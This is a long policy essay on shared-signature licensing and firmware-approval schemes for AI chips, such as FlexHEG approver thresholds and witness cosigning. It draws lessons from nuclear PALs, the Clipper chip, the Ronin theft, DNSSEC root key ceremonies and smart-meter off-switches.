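The extension is meant to prevent what Aarne and Petrie see as a danger of hostage-taking. If all approvers had to sign before the chips could keep running, any one of them could wait until the last week of March and demand concessions. Worse, an approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could refuse every update, locking down everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

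Making extensions easy creates a different problem. Suppose any single approver can extend the current version, and all three have agreed to replace it with a stricter one. One of them could secretly sign an extension of the old version for some of its own data centres. The chips there would have no way of knowing that a newer version existed. With three approvers, each rule for extensions trades one danger for the other:

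| Signatures needed to extend | Who could secretly keep the old rules | Who could hold the chips hostage |
|---|---|---|
| One | Any approver | Only all three together |
| Two | Any two | Any two |
| Three | Nobody, since all would know | Any approver |

Aarne and Petrie think several remedies for secret extensions could work together. One is to require more signatures. Another is to have chips attest which version they are running, though a state could claim that the chips in a secret data centre had been lost in transit. Technical measures might also prevent a key from signing two conflicting versions.

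Even under the rule in the middle row, two of the three approvers could agree to withhold extensions until the third gave them what they wanted. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, because it could force a reluctant state to accept higher safety standards or share the benefits of AI. But the two approvers could just as easily make demands that had nothing to do with safety. With five approvers and a majority rule, three would have to collude, so a larger group offers some protection if its members are independent.

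Extending the current firmware version also does not fix its flaws. Suppose one approver has discovered a vulnerability that lets it bypass the controls on its own chips. The others can extend the current version and keep working, but fixing the vulnerability requires a firmware change, which the approver that benefits can refuse to sign. Petrie and Aarne would allow different thresholds for different kinds of update, so repairs might need fewer signatures than new rules. Somebody would then have to define "repair" narrowly enough that nobody could pass off a new restriction as one.

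Aarne and Petrie's own model of an agreement between two rivals suggests how serious this could be. Continued cooperation is worth 1 in the model. A state that breaks the agreement restarts the race. With values Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, winning the race is worth 1.5, and the race has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe for both sides. Losing is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%.

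If both sides can respond quickly, neither is likely to have odds that good. A state that could free its own chips and veto the repair would have a longer lead while its rival remained restricted. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement that only verifies what chips do would probably be more stable, because a state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once with unrestricted chips. They acknowledge their model is simple and sensitive to its assumptions. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, a 56% chance would be enough.

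### Why major states would want a veto

Approvers could instead adopt a change when at least k of n votes favor it. States might have different numbers of votes, and even some multinational companies might be able to bargain for one. No single state could then block a rule that most of the others thought urgent.

Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept this, because a bloc with enough votes could pass a rule aimed at one of them. Such a rule could apply to everyone on paper and still harm only its target. It might, for example, slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one country uses. The motive could be a political quarrel or a wish to make the leading AI country share its technology.

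A state can protect itself by holding enough votes to block any change. If a change needs k of n votes, the state must hold n − k + 1, one more than the n − k that Aarne and Petrie give. For example, if a change needs seven of ten votes, the state must hold four, because if it held only three, the other seven would be enough to outvote it.

Votes on membership are the most dangerous, because an update can change who approves later updates. Under a two-of-three rule, two approvers could remove the third in a single vote and never need to consult it again. A state that expected to be in the minority would therefore want a veto over changes to the voting rule, even if it would accept majority decisions on other matters.

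Some states might still choose majority voting. A supermajority could restrain one state that was gathering too much power, and Aarne and Petrie think governments might agree to this if they were unsure enough which state would be restrained. But in 2026 the countries with the most AI chips can guess fairly well that they would be the targets.

Petrie and colleagues describe an alternative to shared signing called binding commitments, in which each owner locks its own devices to a set of rules for a fixed time and cannot undo this early. Two rivals could make matching commitments, and each side's chips can prove to the other that the commitment exists. If the rivals routinely renewed well before expiry, a failure to renew would serve as a warning. Neither would hold a key to the other's chips. But they could not tighten the rules in an emergency unless both agreed, and either could leave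 when its commitment ran out.

### Whether a veto spreads power

Sastry and colleagues raise the main objection to their own start switch. It can be seen as spreading power, because nobody can begin a dangerous training run alone, but also as concentrating "enormous power" in each party that can veto a technical advance. They note that well-meant efforts elsewhere to let many groups block decisions that affect them have prevented useful projects and sometimes defeated their own aims.

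The arithmetic supports both views. Requiring signatures from all three key holders instead of a single holder makes wrongful approvals much rarer but blockages much more common, because any one of the three can block an approval by refusing to sign. An AI company that once had to satisfy one regulator now has to satisfy three.

A signer with a veto cannot make a chip do anything by itself, but it can withhold the last signature that a cluster worth billions of dollars needs until it gets money, technology or a favour in some other dispute. Vetoes on new training also favour whoever is already ahead, because a state whose companies had the best models could refuse everyone else's applications and keep its lead without breaking any rules.

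How much this matters depends on what the veto can stop. Blocking a new frontier training run delays the developer and costs it money, but the delay may make the world safer. Blocking every chip would also shut down hospitals and businesses that use finished models. Aarne and Petrie consider accepting vetoes over the entire industry, reasoning that AI development puts everyone at risk and so should require everyone's consent. They find this most feasible if designers can separate research chips from chips that run existing models, so that the veto applies only to research. That restriction addresses much of the objection from Sastry and colleagues, but it depends on a technical distinction that would be hard to enforce in early versions.

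If a single signer's veto could stop ordinary work, requiring two of three signatures looks better than requiring all three, unless the signers are so close that one order could bind two of them. If a veto could stop only the largest training runs, the case for requiring every signature is stronger.

### What nobody has built

In April 2026, Ansari found no prototype of a system in which several parties jointly approve a training run, and rated the idea "speculative", the lowest of four grades. Proposals to divide the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions were still only concepts.

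No chip prototype appears to have been published since. The October 2026 test with three signers ran in software, for AI agents. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) concerns chips, but it deals with slowing them down while they run, and treats the AI model itself as the possible threat. Companies already use the cryptography for joint signatures to guard cryptocurrency, but nobody has shown it working together with a chip's licence check, a real cluster and signers who distrust one another.

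Two of the four open questions Ansari lists are how to manage the keys and how much delay the approvals would add. Managing the keys includes choosing between separate signatures and shares of one key, and deciding where each holder keeps its backups. A delay of a few seconds at the start of a training run that lasts months would not matter, but a cluster that needed new approval after every breakdown could be idle much of the time.

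Designers also have to decide what happens when a signer does not respond. If the chip treats silence as refusal, a signer who is unable to respond has the same effect as one who objects. If it treats silence as consent, anyone who can cut a signer's connection can in effect obtain that signer's signature. FlexHEG partly solves this problem for rules by letting a majority of approvers extend the current version, but a three-of-three licence has no equivalent.

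None of the proposals names the signers or specifies who would choose them, although the benefit of shared signing depends mostly on who they are. A state asked to accept such chips would want to know which governments could give orders to each signer, and whether any one government could control enough signers to produce a valid signature or block one.

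## What other systems of shared control have shown

Nobody has run a licensing scheme for AI chips, but people have shared control of other valuable keys for more than sixty years. Five cases are useful: the locks and staffing rules for American nuclear weapons; the US government's Clipper chip of 1993; the Ronin cryptocurrency network, which thieves robbed in 2022; the key at the top of the internet's naming system; and the remote off-switches in smart electricity meters.

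| System | Who held the keys | How many had to act | Who chose them | What went wrong or was feared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons | The military, under the president | One code to unlock a weapon, and at least two people present | The president and the chain of command | An ally, a thief or a rogue officer using a weapon |
| Clipper chip | Two federal agencies, with half of each key | Both | The US government | Misuse by the government, and hardly any buyers |
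| Ronin | Nine validators, four of them run by one company | Five of nine | Mainly that company | Theft of the users' money |
| Internet root key | Seven officers at each of two sites, plus seven holders of recovery shares | Three of seven, or five of seven for recovery | The key's operator, from volunteers | Loss or misuse of the key, or a botched replacement |
| Electricity meters, as planned in 2010 | Energy suppliers, meter makers and, in Britain, a government control centre | One | Governments and regulators | Somebody cutting off millions of homes |

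Ronin required five signatures and lost the money anyway, because one company's systems could produce all five.

### Nuclear codes and the two-person rule

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents the soldiers guarding a nuclear weapon from arming it until a higher authority sends them the code. The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. Either safeguard can work without the other, but they are easy to confuse, partly because some early locks took a four-digit code that two people could split between them.

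According to the cryptographer Steven Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the United States first wanted permissive action links (PALs) to stop its allies from using American nuclear weapons without permission. Bellovin writes that the locks were also meant to stop enemy countries, terrorists and "rogue (or pressured)" American troops. Around 1960, American inspectors visited an airfield in Germany where a German pilot sat in a ready-to-launch aircraft loaded with US nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot tried to take off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

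AI chips abroad are in a similar position to U.S. nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries. One country supplied the hardware, another possesses it, and inspectors provide only weak control. The United States used permissive action links (PALs) to build the need for permission into the weapons themselves.

The armed forces resisted PALs for a long time. They eventually accepted the locks because they could then spread weapons out in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without losing control of them. CNAS similarly argues that built-in controls on chips could allow wider sales. But installing the locks was slow. President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe in 1962. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision on fitting them to Minuteman missiles until a feasibility report was ready. In 1974, when two NATO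 members were fighting each other, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no PAL. Installation took two more years, finishing 14 years after Kennedy's order, even though the government owned all the weapons.

According to a well-known story, the secret code for launching Minuteman missiles was set to eight zeros for years. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) objected that the 2004 article behind the story had confused PALs with "use control systems", which prevent the launch of a weapon. The story is poor evidence about PALs, but if true, it shows what can happen when the people who run a control worry more about permission arriving too late than about misuse. The Navy had a similar worry because messages do not reliably reach submarines. It left PALs off its weapons at sea and relied on a procedure that needed several keys and most of the crew.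 It added a coded control later.

Neither permissive action links nor the two-person rule restrains the president. The two officers in a launch centre belong to the same service and are expected to act together when a valid order comes. The rule protects against one person's theft, madness or mistake. A chipmaker that required two employees to sign each firmware release would get the same kind of protection. An outsider would have to bribe both employees, but the chief executive or a court could order both to sign.

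PALs do help against coercion low in the chain of command. A soldier who does not know the code cannot give it up under threat, just as data centre staff could not produce a licence that only a distant authority can sign. Anyone trying to coerce access would then have to target whoever has the code.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the owners have different incentives. A nuclear weapon's owner wants it locked almost all the time, while an AI cluster's owner loses money from the first hour it is idle and will press for looser controls all year.

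### Clipper and its two agencies

The Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls and which Nvidia has cited in its case against kill switches, was also an attempt to divide a key between holders. Each chip had its own permanent secret key. *Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes how the government split a copy of each key into two parts and gave one to NIST, an agency of the Commerce Department, and the other to a division of the Treasury. Neither part was useful alone, so investigators who wanted to listen to a call had to show both agencies that they had legal authority and then combine the parts.

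The designers also separated people's duties. Officers from the two agencies watched the chips being programmed but could not program them. They brought the key parts to the investigators on disks but had no machine for decoding calls. Nobody needed to see a key. Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government, so neither was neutral. They offered no estimate of how well the safeguards would work.

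Formally, this was a two-of-two rule. But the Justice Department sponsored the system, the National Security Agency developed it, the FBI was to be its first user, and both key holders belonged to the same executive branch as these agencies. A president could have replaced the heads of all these bodies. Splitting the keys would have protected them well against a burglar or a dishonest clerk, but much less well against an administration that had decided to misuse them.

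The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) records proposals to divide each key into more than two parts and to use k-of-n arrangements. It also lists the courts, commercial firms, the manufacturers and the customers as other possible key holders. A third executive agency would have added little protection, but a court would have added more because a president cannot dismiss a federal judge.

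Clipper failed before anyone could find out how the two agencies would behave. When Denning and Smid wrote in September 1994, the agencies had released no operational keys. Clipper failed because few people wanted it, and its use was voluntary, even for federal agencies. AT&T was the only company to finish a product based on it, a device that plugged into a telephone and cost more than $1,000. By early 1996, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 devices in that product line, including versions without the Clipper chip.

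In 1994 Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's own laboratories, found a flaw in Clipper that let users keep the strong encryption while shutting the government out. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw, because a growing store of everybody's keys was a very attractive target and the scheme needed special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* puts the most weight on the technology industry's argument that the policy would hold back American companies' growth abroad. By the end of the decade the government had relaxed its export rules for encryption and given up on the policy.

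The record therefore shows that people did not see two agencies of one government as independent guardians when those agencies could decrypt their calls, but it does not show that shared keys fail in general. A company in Brazil would probably also doubt the independence of the US Commerce and Treasury departments if they jointly signed AI licences, and would be right to count their two signatures as one.

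Clipper is a poorer guide to what buyers will accept, because callers who disliked it could use something cheaper. A company that needs 20,000 advanced AI chips has far fewer alternatives, so it might accept terms that telephone buyers refused in 1994.

### Ronin's nine keys

Ronin is a blockchain network that the company Sky Mavis built for its online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", which held the funds and paid them out when five of the network's nine validators had signed. On 23 March 2022 a thief used five validators' signatures to take 173,600 units of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and $25.5 million in a digital currency tied to the dollar, together worth more than $500 million.

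Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation connected with the game. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO for help in November 2021, when it had more users than it could handle. The Axie DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems could still produce five signatures.

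It helps to count key holders instead of keys. Sky Mavis held four of the nine keys, so there were at most six separate holders. A payment needed five keys, so before November Sky Mavis and any one other validator could have made one, and an attacker needed control of two holders. With the leftover permission, control of Sky Mavis alone was enough, although the formal rule still required five of nine keys.

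No alarm sounded, either. The company discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw money.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had required only five validators to approve a payment because some validators lagged behind the network, and a higher threshold would have delayed payments. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine. An attacker inside the company who controlled the same five validators would then have needed three more. But any two validators could now block every payment, so Sky Mavis, which had four, could freeze the money on its own.

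Ronin also called its small set of validators the root cause, and planned to expand it from nine to 21 and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators helps only if new organizations run them. If Sky Mavis had run 11 of the 21 validators under a simple majority rule, the network would have been as exposed as before.

For AI chips, the most worrying detail is that two friendly organisations created the extra signing right as a sensible way to cope with a rush of transactions, with no intention of weakening the rule, and then forgot about it. Licensing authorities that had to sign more than a hundred thousand licences a day would face the same temptation. If one country's signing system broke down, its neighbour might offer to sign for it until the repair was done, and could then satisfy a two-of-three rule alone. Anyone relying on such a rule would need to know every standing permission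 among the signers, as well as who holds which key.

Unlike stolen cryptocurrency, a fraudulent chip licence expires, but if the fraud took six days to discover, most of a week-long licence would already have been used.

### The root key ceremonies

The internet's domain name system turns a name such as icann.org into the numerical address of a computer. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures to the answers, so a forger cannot send people to the wrong machine. Each level authenticates the keys of the level below, starting from a single root key. IANA, a function of the non-profit ICANN, operates this key.

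Outside volunteers help to guard it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 14 cryptographic officers, seven for the site on each coast of the United States, and seven holders of recovery shares. Volunteers submit statements of interest, and nobody directly affiliated with ICANN, its subsidiary PTI or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, may serve. The 21 come from 17 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile, China and Iceland, and only three are American. At Ronin, by contrast, the company that ran the system held almost half the keys.

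The officers hold smart cards, and three of the seven at a site must use theirs before the signing hardware will work. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* sets out who else must attend. An administrator follows a script while a witness records any departure from it. Two more people open the two safes. An outside auditor and somebody from Verisign also attend, and members of the public may watch. With support staff, a ceremony needs about 13 people.

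If the hardware at both sites were lost, recovery would take five of the seven share holders, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, so the system could survive the loss of two shares. IANA starts planning a new set when more than one share is lost, according to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. Share holders are advised to keep the card in a safe deposit box at a local bank and to send in a photograph of it with a secret phrase once a year.

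The ceremonies produce very few signatures. A month or two before each one, Verisign sends IANA the public keys it will use in the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). The root key signs them, and Verisign uses its own key for the daily signing during that quarter. The officers therefore decide which everyday key the internet will trust, but have no say in what Verisign signs with it.

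The system has a good record. In January 2026, IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key with no exceptions. The system passed a harder test that October, when ICANN replaced the key for only the second time. ICANN had to postpone the first replacement, due in 2017, by a year (ICANN, 2026), but later found that it had caused minimal disruption. According to ICANN's *Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026), the second replacement went to schedule, and the new key began signing on 11 October at 14:00 UTC with no sign of widespread trouble. ICANN reported the change complete four days later.

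The key replacement depended on people ICANN does not control. Every operator of a server that checks the signatures needed to have the new key installed beforehand, and ICANN warned them not to assume that automatic updates had worked. Operators had a strong reason to cooperate, since a server without the new key would have started rejecting genuine answers. The owner of a smuggled AI chip would have no such reason to install a new licensing key. Changing the signature algorithm, which chip designers may also have to do one day, is a separate project. ICANN's consultation on it, *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), closed in April and drew 12 submissions, ranging from broad support to technical objections.

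It is hard to say how much of this trust comes from the ceremony, because the ceremony has never had to settle a dispute. BTW Media argues that its value lies in turning a hidden privilege into a sequence of steps that outsiders can challenge. That seems right, but outsiders can challenge only whether the staff followed the script. The officers do not judge whether a request is wise, and nobody makes money if they refuse it. Both sites are in the United States, so an American court could reach the hardware and the staff, though not most of the officers.

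A ceremony would suit some AI-chip keys much better than others. A million chips on weekly licences would need about 13 million signatures between one quarterly root ceremony and the next. If a ceremony approved only the automated signer's key each quarter, the officers could confirm that the key was genuine while a captured licensing office misused it every day. Firmware is a better match because makers release it rarely, and in some designs its key can override the licence key. FlexHEG's rules might expire every three months, which would match the timing of the ceremonies. A public ceremony could not make an approver sign those rules, but everybody would see who had refused.

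### Off-switches in electricity meters

Electricity meters are the closest technical analogue to a licensed chip. They are mass-produced devices in other people's buildings, they carry out signed commands, and their makers can change the firmware. The energy industry wanted a remote off-switch mainly for customers who did not pay, because sending staff to change a meter is expensive and sometimes dangerous. With the switch, a supplier could move such a customer to prepayment from its office.

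In *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria of Cambridge University warned that somebody who took over a national control centre could cut off tens of millions of homes and lock the suppliers out of their own meters. The attacker might be a hostile state, a terrorist group, a criminal demanding a ransom or a disgruntled former employee. In *Smart meter security* (2011), they estimated that contractors might need a year or more to visit every house during the recovery, and that replacing 100 million European meters could cost $20 billion and take five years.

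Their proposal borrowed from nuclear command. The armed forces have to be sure that an enemy who kills the president has not disabled the arsenal, so the system passes authority to successors and, for some weapons, to combinations of more junior officers. With meters the problem is getting the supply back on after an attacker has turned it off. Anderson and Fuloria worked towards an answer in steps:

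- Every meter could store the public keys of all six big British suppliers. If a thief stole one supplier's key, its customers could move to another supplier, which would take over their meters. A careless company would lose business.
- But a thief with the second supplier's key could then seize the first one's meters too. A takeover should therefore need two companies, or a company and the regulator.
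- The regulator's key could be in equipment that normally allows only a few thousand takeovers a day, so that even a successful attack would spread slowly.
- Each meter could also store a backup public key. The matching private key might stay in a bank vault until the regulator persuaded a court to release it.

The daily limit on takeovers guards against one harm but can prolong another. In the paper's example, an attacker threatens a supplier that has four million customers. At 4,000 takeovers a day, moving all of them to safety would take 1,000 days. The regulator would need a way to lift the limit in an emergency, and attackers would then target that mechanism.

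The paper has smaller ideas that would also fit chips. A meter could give 14 days' notice before it switches to prepayment, which would expose a mass attack before it took effect. It could also hold a small reserve of electricity that the customer releases with a button. In a shortage, the supplier could raise a household's price tenfold for two hours instead of cutting the power. Anderson and Fuloria would not give everybody an emergency "on" switch, because people who owed money would use it. An override held by chip owners would defeat licensing for the same reason.

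They also asked who would be liable, and suggested that a regulator might be less keen to control everything if it had to pay when things went wrong. The published chip designs contain little about who would compensate the owner of a cluster that stopped because of a wrongful refusal. An authority that paid nothing would have less reason to be careful.

Experience with prepayment electricity meters supports suspicion of every party. In South Africa's large programme of the 1990s, the state electricity company, local distributors, sales agents, customers and equipment makers had conflicting interests, and many of them tried to defraud the others. In another case, criminals stole a machine that issued prepayment codes and used it to sell electricity at a discount, which closely resembles stealing a licence signer for AI chips, on a small scale. A fault in the meters also forced the replacement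 of 55,000 in Soweto.

Britain's programme later faced a dispute over a shared key. According to a *Financial Times* report described by Computer Weekly in 2016, an unnamed official said that all the meters were to use the same encryption key and that the intelligence agency GCHQ had stepped in to add protection. The government replied, in a statement carried by Pinsent Masons, that talk of loopholes was based on a misunderstanding and that GCHQ had helped design the system in layers. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is more accurate.

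A meter stays on until someone sends a command to turn it off, whereas a licensed chip stops unless it receives a message renewing its licence. The main fear with meters is therefore a false command, while chips can be shut down by a missing renewal. A sudden worldwide shutdown is less likely with chips, because each would run until its licence expired, but a strike, a flood or a lapsed budget at the authority could stop them without any attack.

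### Frequency, disputes and money

None of these systems required decisions as often as chip licensing would. A root-key officer travels to one or two ceremonies a year. Clipper's agencies would have acted more often. Blaze cites an official count of 3,194 wiretaps in the United States in a single year, which would have meant about nine requests a day if every one had involved a Clipper telephone. A licensing authority with a million chips on weekly licences would sign about 143,000 licences a day. At that rate, the careful human steps that make the older systems reassuring would apply only to the policy behind the licences, not to each licence.

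Licensing decisions would also meet more resistance than root-key signatures, which nobody appeals against, or wiretaps, whose targets usually do not know about them in time to object. A company whose licence had lapsed would know immediately, hire lawyers, call its government and perhaps threaten to move its business elsewhere. The courts and ministries that pressed Apple and Anthropic never had cause to do the same to a root-key officer, so the calm ceremonies are weak evidence of how officers would behave under pressure.

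Thieves obtained signing power in two of these fields, cryptocurrency and prepaid electricity, and in both a valid signature could be turned into cash. The root key and the Clipper key halves offered much less to an ordinary criminal. Five cases are too few to prove a pattern, and a theft of nuclear secrets would probably be kept secret. But permission to run a cluster worth billions of dollars is the kind of thing people steal for profit, and a state might want it for other reasons.

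## Limiting what a key can do and recording its use

Thieves have gained the ability to sign before, and governments have put heavy pressure on key holders, so the designers of a chip-licensing scheme should expect one of its keys to be compromised eventually. They can limit the damage by giving each key less power or by making its use hard to hide.

For AI chips, these safeguards are still proposals, as is licensing itself. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that makers could add licensing to existing chips only if those chips had suitable firmware. Many older chips will therefore stay outside any scheme throughout their useful lives, which weakens the control but also limits what anyone could do with a captured key.

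### Checking chips without being able to stop them

A key that cannot stop a chip is much less dangerous in the wrong hands. Under a verification-only agreement, FlexHEG's guarantee processors would record what the chips had done, and the chips' owners would decide whether to prove it to anyone. Petrie and colleagues propose that each processor issue signed receipts for its work. Other processors could combine the receipts into a simpler claim, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure.

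Receipts can also show that something did not happen. Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the receipts account for 500,000 chip-hours of serving customers, 150,000 of small experiments and 70,000 of idle time, no time is left for a secret training run. If they add up to 600,000, an inspector will ask how the other 120,000 were used.

An owner could decline an illegal request, but a rival state might then assume the worst and respond with sanctions.

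Verification without licensing avoids wrongful licence refusals but cannot stop a forbidden training run. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement based only on verification could unravel suddenly, since every participant would still have unrestricted chips and could immediately switch them to banned work. A government may also have hidden chips that appear to be lost. If chips needed licences, other states could regain some confidence by making sure that nobody renewed the licences for the missing chips. Without licences, they would have to rely on inspectors and spies.

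*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a compromise that lets a rival see licences but not veto them. Each state would use a small, known set of its own chips to approve licences for the rest of its chips, and the rival would monitor all communication with that set. A secret cluster would need licences like any other, so the rival would learn of it but could not shut it down. Saboteurs might attack the approving chips, so the paper suggests keeping backups in highly secure places. The compromise protects states from each other, but a company would still need its own government's permission.

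Verification works only if chips report accurately even when their owners don't want them to. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data sent between chips, but also cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip metering for governance. Similar hardware has a mixed security record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security technologies that Intel and AMD build into their processors. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, but fixing a flaw in the circuits could require replacing millions of chips.

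### A minimum that nobody can withdraw

A scheme that uses licences can still guarantee chip owners some computing without a licence. Aarne and Petrie compare FlexHEG's baseline ruleset, which sets the minimum a chip always allows, to a bill of rights.

In one version, a chip would run anything once it had confirmed that it belonged to a small cluster with only slow links to the outside. The designers would set the permitted size at roughly what a malicious person could assemble anyway from consumer chips, so this exemption would add little danger. It would also prevent a government from using the chips to ban a small model everywhere.

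The baseline could also include the permanent "safe" approvals that Petrie and colleagues propose for popular models. If authorities approved most of those models and other common workloads, most of the chips that serve customers could run without a licence, and only developers would need to apply for one. A captured office could then delay new AI research but could not threaten a hospital that used an approved model.

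States might also be more willing to accept majority voting on rule changes, because a state that disliked a new rule could let its chips fall back to the baseline and keep its services running. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that a major state would accept being excluded from frontier research indefinitely.

Permanent approvals would make some bribes more valuable, because a corrupt approval would last as long as the chips do, while a corrupt licence runs out in a week. It would make sense to require more signatures for a permanent approval than for a licence, and to prevent any state from approving its own workloads. The small-cluster exemption also becomes riskier as algorithms improve. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be too difficult for early versions of FlexHEG.

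They also consider a "ratchet", under which rules could only become more permissive. Designers could create one by never forcing owners to install updates, since owners would then accept only the updates that gave them more freedom. This would protect owners from a later government that wanted to tighten the rules, but nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw or accept a new restriction when a new danger appeared. A ratchet would suit a scheme that started very strict, perhaps after a major accident, and then added exceptions as people learned which work was safe.

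### One signature for every chip

An authority that signs a separate licence for each chip, as in Petrie's 2024 design, can single out one company. The weekly signatures in Vitalik Buterin's scheme prevent this because each one works for every industrial AI chip. The signed message might permit all such chips to run in week 37, and any owner could copy it from another.

Corrupt signers could still try to help one army during a pause by signing that week's message and giving it only to that army. As an optional defence, Buterin suggests that each chip could require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record shared by many computers. Signatures that started the army's chips would then be available to everyone else. Buterin prefers this kind of technical limit to a pause enforced only by law, which he expects would gradually acquire exemptions for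 favoured users.

The scheme prevents captured or coerced signers from singling out one owner, but it does not protect against an order to stop every chip. Because the signers cannot stop a single offender, a court or the police would have to, and they may be unable to reach a laboratory abroad. The scheme would work best alongside verification, which could identify the offender and leave enforcement to the courts and police.

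### Making secret signatures public

Where an authority does sign separate licences, outsiders can at least make sure that it signs none of them secretly. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, proposed a method for any authority whose signatures many computers trust, such as a company that signs software updates. Applied to AI chips, it might work like this:

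1. The factory stores the authority's public key in each chip, together with the public keys of 100 independent witnesses and a rule that at least 67 of them must cosign every licence.
2. The authority sends each proposed licence to the witnesses.
3. Each witness runs quick automatic checks. It confirms that the licence has the next number in the sequence and contains the correct digest of the previous entry, so that nobody can rewrite the past.
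4. The witness adds the licence to its own public log and cosigns it.
5. The authority attaches the cosignatures and sends the licence to the owner. The chip runs only if it finds enough valid ones, and it can check them without a network connection.

A thief with the authority's key, or an official under threat, could still sign a licence, but chips would reject it unless at least 67 of the 100 witnesses had cosigned it. Even if 33 witnesses were corrupt, at least 34 honest ones would have seen it. A government that secretly ordered a licence for a military cluster would therefore reveal it to the people it wanted to hide it from.

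The threshold of 67 also prevents the authority from keeping two versions of the log. Any two groups of 67 witnesses have at least 34 members in common. If no more than 33 witnesses are corrupt, at least one of these shared members is honest and will not cosign a second version that contradicts the first. Chips could also require a minimum number of witnesses from each of several regions, so that no single bloc's witnesses would be enough.

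Witnesses have an easier job than the key holders in a k-of-n scheme. They only have to make sure that a licence becomes public, not judge whether it is wise, so a university library could be a witness, and there can be many witnesses. In tests with simulated network delays, Syta and colleagues had more than 8,000 witnesses cosign a statement in about two seconds. Their software combined the cosignatures into one of less than 100 bytes if nearly all the witnesses took part.

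If an authority had licences cosigned one at a time, at two seconds each, it could get only 43,200 cosigned in a day, and a million chips on week-long licences need more than three times that. Syta and colleagues suggest working in batches. The authority would combine the digests of a day's licences in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one digest represented the whole batch. The witnesses would cosign that digest, and each chip would receive its own licence plus about 18 digests proving that the licence was in the batch. The authority would also have to publish the full list of licences, because witnesses who saw only the final digest could cosign a batch without learning what was in it.

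A full list could harm owners by revealing how many chips each company was running. Code names would hide that, but would also make it harder for outsiders to spot favouritism. A large enough group of witnesses could also hold up licences by refusing to cosign. For software updates, Syta and colleagues suggest accepting few or no cosignatures when the user installs an update by hand. That fallback does not suit AI chips, because the owner may be the person the licence is meant to restrain.

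Witness cosigning, like a public key ceremony, suits chipmakers' rare firmware releases better than it suits licences. If the source code is public, witnesses can build the firmware themselves and check that they get the same file as the maker. A maker that wanted to sign a special version for one customer would have to show it to the witnesses.

Witness cosigning does not help when a government is willing to use force openly. Suppose a minister publicly orders the authority to license a dangerous training run. The witnesses confirm that the licence is next in the sequence, then publish and cosign it, and the chips start. The witnesses could refuse to cosign licences that broke a published policy, but they would then hold a veto, and the minister would have a reason to threaten them too.

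### Numbering every signature

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each FlexHEG approver's private key inside a guarantee processor to stop approvers from secretly extending old rules after agreeing to replace them. The processor would put a serial number or time stamp on everything it signed and keep track of what it had signed, and it would not sign two versions of the rules that could be in force at the same time.

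The numbers could also help outsiders. If an approver's published signatures were numbered 40, 41 and 43, the other approvers would want to see number 42. However, the counter is useful only if the key cannot sign anything outside the device, which makes backups harder. Each backup would have to be in a similar device, and the devices would somehow have to share one count. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

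### Looking for hidden powers

A public log does not help if the chip also has a secret off-switch. That is one reason Petrie and Aarne want FlexHEG to be open to outside checks. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip design, could provide some of the parts.

A published design may still contain a subtle weakness that its designers hid in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states design the most sensitive parts together and justify each choice to one another. If the states do not trust each other enough for that, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every message would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would not be enough to get forbidden work through, but a fault in either, deliberate or not, could stop the chip.

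Aarne and Petrie think that doubling the security hardware might raise its cost from 5% to 10% of the system's cost. Their rough guess is that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. A duplicated design would therefore probably need government support.

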